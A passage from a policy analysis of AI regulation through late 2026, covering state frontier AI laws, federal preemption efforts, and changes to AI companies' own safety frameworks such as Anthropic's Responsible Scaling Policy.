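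Governor Kathy Hochul then narrowed New York's RAISE Act, roughly as California had replaced SB 1047 with the narrower SB 53. Her opening proposal to legislators was almost identical to SB 53, City & State New York (2025) reported. She reportedly threatened to veto the act if she could not replace the whole text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Legislators won back some of their provisions, and she signed the act in December 2025 on condition that they amend it the following year.

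Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The complaint had some merit, because the bill did not define how much risk was unreasonable. But the amendments removed the ban, even though the final law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, which it could have used to supply that definition.

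Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. The amendments Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 mostly align the act with SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's law is still somewhat stricter for large developers than California's, with a shorter reporting deadline, a dedicated supervisor and higher fines for repeated violations. But neither state forbids them to release a dangerous model.

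The two laws are not fully independent evidence of what a sensible AI law looks like. Once California had a law, Hochul could present a weaker text as alignment with it. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, New York's legislators could have defended the stricter text in the same way.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois also copied much of California's approach, but it became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, a duty that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits start in January 2028. As in New York, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

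California's legislators had planned to give auditors until 2030 to prepare, but later dropped the audit requirement. Illinois legislators are counting on finding enough qualified auditors by 2028. They may be wrong, since nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law.

The audit in California's SB 1047 would have been more demanding than the one in Illinois. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had met the bill's own requirements, including reasonable care over safeguards, and the attorney general could have asked for their full report. The Illinois audit only checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company that promises to run ten specific tests can fail by running nine. Unless customers or investors object, developers could respond to the law by making vaguer promises, such as "appropriate testing", that are hard for an auditor to fault.

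Even so, the Illinois audit will provide information that no other state law does. Officials in California can read a developer's account of its own tests, but they have no regular way to check whether it is true. An auditor who sees the company's records could discover that it skipped a test or ignored the result, which would be useful even if the framework were modest.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as a significant step beyond California and New York, and as an addition to the patchwork of state laws. The audit adds work, but it does not conflict with another state's version, because no other state has one. It may also protect people outside Illinois, because a company usually has one framework for all its customers, and a fault found in the Illinois audit would usually be in that shared framework. Dougherty (2026) reported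 legislators' estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, which makes it expensive for a developer to avoid all three.

### The EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm from AI. Anyone claiming compensation for another's fault normally has to prove the fault, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software. A rejected job applicant, for example, may suspect that a hiring program is biased but have no access to its test results.

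The directive would have let a court order the company to give such an applicant evidence about a high-risk system. If the applicant then showed that the company had breached a relevant duty and that the breach had probably affected the program's decision, the court could have presumed the causal link. The company could still have won by proving that its breach had made no difference.

The Commission announced in its annual work programme in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, because it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the member states. Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris the same week, which made people suspect American pressure. But the Commission must have prepared the programme earlier, and the governments of several member states had long doubted that the directive was necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's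 technology chief, connected the decision with the Commission's wish to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, will fill part of the gap. A person injured by a defective AI product, such as a patient harmed by a faulty medical program, will not have to prove that the maker was at fault. But the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a rejected job applicant will still depend on national law and the ordinary rules of evidence.

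### Canada's bill lapses

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed without being defeated in a vote. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, monitor whether their measures worked, publish plain descriptions of the systems, and tell the government if serious harm was likely. For the worst offences, the maximum fine would have been C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was larger.

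Canada's AI bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The suspension ended all unfinished government bills, so this one died without anyone having to explain why Canada should not have an AI law. Critics had already argued for rewriting it because it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so a company could not tell from the text whether the bill covered it, and because it gave much of the enforcement to the ministry that also promoted the AI industry.

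The next government chose not to revive the bill. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. Canada still had a voluntary code for generative AI, which several companies signed in 2023. The code addresses some of the same subjects as the bill, including risk assessment and testing, but a company that breaks it pays no fine.

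### The SANDBOX Act and waivers for single companies

Legislators can also leave a rule in place but exempt particular companies from it. Senator Ted Cruz proposed this in September 2025 in the SANDBOX Act, which Congress has not passed. Under the bill, an AI company could ask the White House's science office to waive or modify a federal regulation for two years, and could renew the waiver for up to ten years in total. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, but the company could appeal a rejection to the White House.

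Suppose a regulation requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, and a company has a model that predicts defaults well but cannot produce reasons for its predictions. The company could apply for a waiver, describe the risks to borrowers, and promise measures to limit them. If officials agreed, it could test the model on real customers without breaking the regulation. It would have to report any harm, and customers could still sue for damages.

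Cruz argued that many regulations predate modern AI and that companies would still have to obey the law. A short, supervised trial can show whether an old rule still has a purpose, and officials could then repeal it for everyone or keep it. But ten years is far longer than such a trial needs. A company with a waiver would also have an advantage over competitors that still had to comply, and large companies can more easily pay lawyers to apply for waivers.

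The bill differs from the EU's regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities help companies comply with the AI Act. It would have little direct effect on frontier safety testing, because it covers only federal regulations, and the duties in California, New York and Illinois come from state law.

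## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Waiving federal regulations would leave the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois in force. Removing them would take preemption, a federal override of state law. President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried repeatedly since May 2025 to preempt state AI laws, but none of their proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### How preemption works

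Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify which kinds of state law it is overriding. If it doesn't, a court may still find that the federal law implicitly overrides a state law, for example when a company cannot obey both. Federal agencies can also override state law, but only with powers Congress has given them, and a president cannot override it by executive order alone.

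Congress can stop states from regulating an activity without regulating it itself. In 1998, for instance, it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access but did not create a federal one. The ban was originally for three years, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2016.

A bare moratorium on state AI laws would stop states from enforcing their rules and would impose no federal duties on developers. A replacement standard replaces state laws with federal duties. A federal minimum, often called a "floor", sets duties for the whole country and lets states require more.

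New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. Under a moratorium, developers would not have to report them at all. A federal 15-day standard that replaced state laws would help people in states without a reporting law, but New York would lose its faster warning. A federal minimum of 15 days would help those states just as much and let New York keep its 72-hour deadline.

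### The moratorium that failed twice

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI regulation, as part of Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, arguing that state regulation would slow growth. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Even Cruz voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and the ban was certain to fail, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators opposed all preemption.

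The ban would have covered nearly every state law aimed specifically at AI, including Colorado's act on discrimination, and Congress offered no safety requirements in exchange. Because the ban would have lasted until 2035, it would also have kept California, New York and Illinois from enforcing the frontier AI laws they later passed.

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add a similar ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump supported the attempt in a social media post that called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, though the ban would not itself have set a federal standard. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill", and Congress left it out of the bill.

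### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then tried to act without Congress. A draft order leaked on 19 November, and he signed a slightly milder version on 11 December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025). Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025) gives three reasons for acting against state laws: fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; some states force "ideological bias" into models; and some state laws reach beyond the state's borders.

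The order does not cancel any state law. Instead, it directs federal officials to put pressure on states in several ways:

- The attorney general must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and deny some broadband money to states on the list.
- Other agencies must consider giving certain grants only to states that have no such law or that promise not to enforce it.
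- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress. He told them not to override state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI, but he did not exempt laws on catastrophic risks. In March 2026 the White House recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard".

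The task force's legal arguments have weaknesses. It may argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate business in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. It may also argue that existing federal regulations override state laws, but there are few federal rules on AI for a state law to conflict with. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the order also lets the task force use any other legal argument.

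The greatest threat to the frontier laws may be the First Amendment, which limits what governments can force people to say. The order tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. Legislators in California and New York replaced bans on unsafe releases with duties to publish information, which may have made their frontier laws easier to challenge on free speech grounds, though courts often let governments require businesses to disclose facts.

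### What the task force and the courts have done

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In April the department joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had filed against Colorado's AI Act. The Act was the only state law Trump had named in his order.

The department's complaint was about discrimination and had little to do with innovation. Colorado required companies to guard against discrimination but exempted AI systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued that this exemption allowed companies to treat people differently by race or sex without the justification that the Constitution requires. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, said Colorado was forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", as quoted in Axios' *Justice Department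 joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). This argument would not work against a law that requires tests of whether AI systems can help people make biological weapons.

Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The court never had to rule on the request, because Colorado replaced the act in May. The lawsuit may have led legislators to act sooner, but Governor Polis had wanted changes for two years, so it is hard to credit the task force with the replacement.

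The FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July, more than three months late. The commission argues that a state law requiring a model to alter truthful answers forces the developer to deceive its customers, and that the federal ban on deception overrides such a law. Its example was the Colorado act, but Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. Even if the commission is right, its theory hardly affects the frontier laws, because a developer can publish a safety framework without changing any of its model's answers.

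In August the Justice Department also supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudifier tools, which make fake nude images of real people, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported that the White House had promised not to target state laws protecting consumers and children.

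On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's law while xAI's lawsuit continued. The judge found that xAI had waited too long to sue and faced no irreparable harm, and that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed. The decision did not address xAI's argument that the law violates free speech, and xAI had not argued that federal law overrides the state law.

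It is therefore hard to tell from these cases whether the administration could defeat a frontier safety law. Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy proposed that it target New York's RAISE Act, arguing that the law made the state a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

### The threat to broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme is a $42 billion federal fund for extending fast internet access. States have up to $21 billion left for purposes other than building networks, such as mapping coverage or making connections affordable. Trump's order would deny this money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

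The Commerce Department was supposed to publish its conditions in March 2026 but had not done so by late September, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). The department had also missed its deadlines for explaining how states could spend the broadband money, so even states with no AI laws were waiting. Senators from both parties wrote to demand an answer.

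The administration may lack the power to withhold the money. When Congress created the fund in 2021, it let officials judge whether a state's spending plans were in the public interest. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the administration's implicit theory is that this lets officials consider a state's AI laws too. But the Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants clearly, and Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the fund. In March 2026 House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) told the agency in charge that it could not restrict states' use of the money.

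A threat to withhold funding for local internet access can work even if officials never carry it out. A legislator from a rural state may drop an AI bill rather than risk losing the money, and the long delay prolongs that risk.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was a replacement standard that, unlike the moratorium, would impose substantial federal duties. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The frameworks would also have to cover risks from models used inside the company.

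Under the draft, developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft also required audits twice a year. Illinois will require one a year, and California and New York require none.

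In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. The draft would also override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content.

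Development and use are hard to separate. A state law that bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm concerns what users see, but it also affects development if a company can comply only by retraining its model. The draft covered only laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, so this law would probably survive, but a company would have good reason to challenge it.

Critics also objected to the ban on stronger state laws. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill turned the current floor into a "federal ceiling". This criticism is only partly fair, because the draft would also have raised the floor for frontier models. Carson's point is stronger for dangers that appear after the law passes. If a new kind of model caused harm in 2028, a state could not respond with its own rules for developers, and Congress might take years to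 act. The ban on state internet taxes also suggests that Congress might extend a three-year limit.

### A Senate plan to block unsafe models

In September 2026 Reuters reported that Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stricter bill. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

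This is close to what California's SB 1047 would have done before Newsom vetoed it, and far from the moratorium effort that Cruz had led a year earlier. If the bill displaced only the state frontier laws, the public would gain protection that no state now provides against dangerous releases. If it displaced all state AI laws, the public would lose other protections, such as those against biased hiring software, that a duty to prevent catastrophes would not replace.

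The negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which laws they meant to override. They also disagreed about who should do the testing. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test the models. A power to block unsafe models would be of little use if officials had to rely on the developer's own tests.

### The House plans of November 2026

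Obernolte and Trahan later wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the state frontier laws, so California could not, for example, add the audits it dropped from SB 53.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a plan that went further in protecting states. It called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

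Somebody would have to decide which law is stronger. Suppose the federal law requires an annual audit and incident reports within 15 days, while New York's requires reports within 72 hours but no audit. If a court compares the laws as a whole, it may find the federal one stronger and strike down New York's deadline. If it compares them duty by duty, developers must have the federal audit and meet New York's deadline. Comparing them duty by duty would protect people better and be easier to apply, and Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by writing that method into the bill.

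The proposals differ in how much they would leave to the states:

| Proposal | State laws displaced | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Enforce general laws, such as those against fraud |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | State AI laws generally; no text published | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Regulate use; help enforce the federal standards |
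| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws; no text published | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | New duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports | Enforce general laws; regulate companies and people that use AI; protect minors; set rules for state purchases |
| Trahan's plan, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Keep or pass stronger laws |

### One national standard or state action

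The administration's case for a national standard rests largely on the cost of a patchwork of state laws and the race with China, but there are other arguments. Only the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon. Voters in every state also elect the legislators who write a national law, whereas people in Texas have no say in a New York law that developers follow everywhere.

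States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before, according to a MultiState count reported by S&P Global Market Intelligence. This figure overstates the burden on frontier developers because it includes laws on subjects such as deepfakes. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. Opponents of state regulation sometimes cite the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, but most of those never became law.

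Supporters of state action reply that Congress has had years to pass a national law and has not. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes states as filling the vacuum. States can also revise their laws faster than Congress usually does, as Colorado and New York have shown, and a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one.

States can also act after something goes wrong, without waiting for Congress. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over that summer's cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let states keep enforcing general laws, so a case based on those laws could still go ahead, but one based on a state law on frontier AI might not.

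The case for national rules is strong for testing frontier models, because the dangers cross state borders and the federal government has the most expertise. But it does not justify removing state laws before a national law exists, which could leave a gap in protection. A federal minimum standard that states could exceed would provide national protection without that risk, though companies would still have to follow several sets of rules.

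### The position in December 2026

California's frontier AI law remains in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Trump's order also remains in force, but neither the task force nor the FTC has obtained a ruling that federal law overrides a state AI law.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Any bill that has not passed by then will expire. Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that let them decide which bills the Senate and its Commerce Committee consider. Even in June, before the elections, the Washington Legal Foundation, which favours free markets, thought preemption would require a bipartisan compromise (WLF 2026).

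A moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them now has very little chance of passing, since most Democrats oppose it. But Trump can veto a strict federal law, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Trump would have to accept real duties for developers, and Democrats would have to decide how many state laws they were willing to give up. Until they agree, states can continue to pass their own AI laws.

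## Companies' changes to their own safety commitments

While Congress debates preemption, the most detailed AI safety requirements in the United States are still those companies write for themselves. A company can loosen them by publishing a new version of its safety framework, without a legislative vote or public consultation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest version of a framework first published in September 2023, sets out how the company makes such changes. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

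### Anthropic's original promise

The 2023 policy was based on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place before it went further. For example, if tests had shown that a new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have needed filters to block such requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. If these were not ready, the company would have had to wait, whatever its competitors did. Such a promise is called a pause commitment.

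The policy seems to have led Anthropic to take safety measures it might otherwise have delayed. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version, it said the earlier versions had led it to build more accurate filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), in May 2025, and reported that it had done so alone and at reasonable cost. This is the company's judgement of its own policy, but it counts against the claim that a demanding safety requirement must seriously harm the firm that follows it.

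Anthropic had already loosened some details of its safety commitments. In October 2024 it admitted that it had fallen short of its own rules in a few ways during their first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a task several times. The company then extended the limit to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed tests. That explanation is plausible, but doubling the limit was a large change to make after a three-day delay.

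In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. This made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3 and had to meet it. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people were more likely to misuse one by getting around its filters than by stealing it.

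### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new text separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most clearly from its own commitments for models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent a new biological weapon. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to "SL4", the second-highest level on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting such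 threats. It could therefore release a model that did not meet the standard it recommends to everyone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If it has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
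- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within two months of each other, and one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are careful. It could still choose to delay, and it added a sentence in April 2026 to make that clear. But a binding promise would be most useful in this situation, because this is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

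### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had found its danger thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nor did passing prove the risk was high, because answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic also reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

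Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to change how a company decides that it has reached one, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to wait, since Anthropic was already adding the safeguards in doubtful cases. Its main complaint was that doubtful evidence would not persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

Politics was another reason. In 2023 Anthropic hoped governments would step in before models reached the highest thresholds. By February 2026 it described the political climate as "anti-regulatory", with federal officials giving priority to competitiveness and growth. That was accurate at the time, since President Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty and was trying to override state laws, but it has become less so. Illinois passed its audit law in July, and by September senators from both parties were discussing a power to block unsafe models.

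Anthropic also argued that no company could build the strongest safeguards by itself. RAND's top security level, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND judged that reaching it was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to reach SL5 before training its next model might have to wait years to train it. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

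This is Anthropic's most persuasive argument, because a promise nobody can keep will eventually be broken or explained away. But the company had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, so it gave up the commitment before anyone knew what keeping it would have required. It also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

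### What Anthropic added

The new policy requires much more disclosure than the old one. The table compares the policy before the rewrite with version 3.4, in force since July 2026.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | No training or release until they are adequate | Delay promised only in the two situations above |
| Safeguards for future models | Set for each safety level, though largely undefined for the highest | No fixed list; developers should argue that the risk is contained |
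| Public reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert advice on the company's assessments | Full public review of a risk report in some cases |
| Safety goals | No published roadmap | A public roadmap, on which the company grades itself |

In a risk report, Anthropic has to explain what its models can do, how its safeguards work and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so it would be hard to hide a serious problem from staff.

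The roadmap consists of goals that Anthropic describes as public but not "hard commitments". One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026. This is progress, though Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result.

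A report must undergo outside review if it covers a highly capable model and its public version omits something important. The trust can also require a review, which may be private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and need the trust's approval. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and, in a public review, have 30 days to comment, so the company may have made its decision before the public reads their objections.

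METR carried out a review of this kind before Anthropic had declared any model highly capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This public disagreement on an important point is better evidence of the review's independence than any clause in the policy. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose any removal.

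### Critics and defenders of the rewrite

Critics argue that promising to explain a risk is no substitute for promising not to take it. A pause commitment matters only when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic dropped its own just as that expense was becoming apparent. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race they now cite as their excuse. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. His criticism fits the industry as a whole better than it fits Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and the Illinois audit law, although neither requires companies to pause.

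Defenders reply that a careful company does more good by leading the field than by staying out of it. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrated this with numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks advanced AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. By those estimates, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points if Anthropic stops and nobody else does.

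The calculation depends on Anthropic's opinion of itself. OpenAI could apply the 80 per cent figure to itself and reach the same conclusion, and if every company reasons this way, none will stop. The calculation also omits the possibility that a pause by a leading company would persuade other companies to slow down or a government to act.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that companies copy one another's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California and New York later made them compulsory. A company can have this kind of influence without making an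 unbreakable promise.

But companies that copy a leader when it tightens its rules may also copy one that loosens them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the practices being copied are good enough, calling Anthropic's standard "still woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He also argues that by racing to stay ahead, the company makes others race too.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy had less legal effect than it might have, because the company uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with laws such as California's. That law lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic can revise the policy without changing what the state can enforce. For the same reason, the state probably could not have enforced the old pause commitment.

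### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened it. In April, for example, the trust gained its power to demand an outside review. Others loosened its requirements. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the complete risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. The company made this change because it wanted to restrict very sensitive information as it grew.

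The most important change was to the threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the rate of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If the computing power and efficiency behind a model normally improve ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold at the doubled rate.

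In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI. For example, if human researchers were running out of ideas and made only half as much progress as before, and AI tools made up the difference, AI would account for half of all progress but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a runaway process, in which each model builds a better one, and that steady progress is not evidence of such a process. That reading of the threshold's purpose is sensible, but it also means a company can depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the threshold.

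On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, the company disclosed that it had met the threshold, in a stock market listing filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen in current ones.

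By the logic of Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company had to have the required safeguards in place before crossing a major threshold, or stop. The current policy calls for measures that include ambitious security projects, complete records of AI development and a risk report with outside review. Anthropic writes that it expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks but cannot "make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

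### Changes at xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other companies' frameworks were weak to begin with. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries such as aviation. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries had decades to develop their methods.

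Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that "would" had become "may" in xAI's. Such a change can remove a commitment. If a company writes that it "would" shut down a model that helped someone make a weapon, an auditor can fault it for leaving the model running, but not if it writes only that it "may". The wording matters more now that Illinois will have auditors check companies against their own frameworks.

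The same kind of comparison covers Google DeepMind's safety framework, which went from version 2.0 to version 3.0 in 2025. Version 3.0 added a danger threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Counting only weakened phrases would miss additions like this, so each revision has to be judged clause by clause.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's public text may not match its practice. A company might write "may" on its lawyers' advice and still shut down every dangerous model, or it might promise a lot and do little. Comparing versions of a commitment therefore shows what outsiders can hold a company to, but not necessarily how safe its models are.

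OpenAI made its commitments depend on its competitors' actions before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause qualifies OpenAI's commitment to hold back a model that reaches its "High" threshold. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

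### How marginal-risk clauses work

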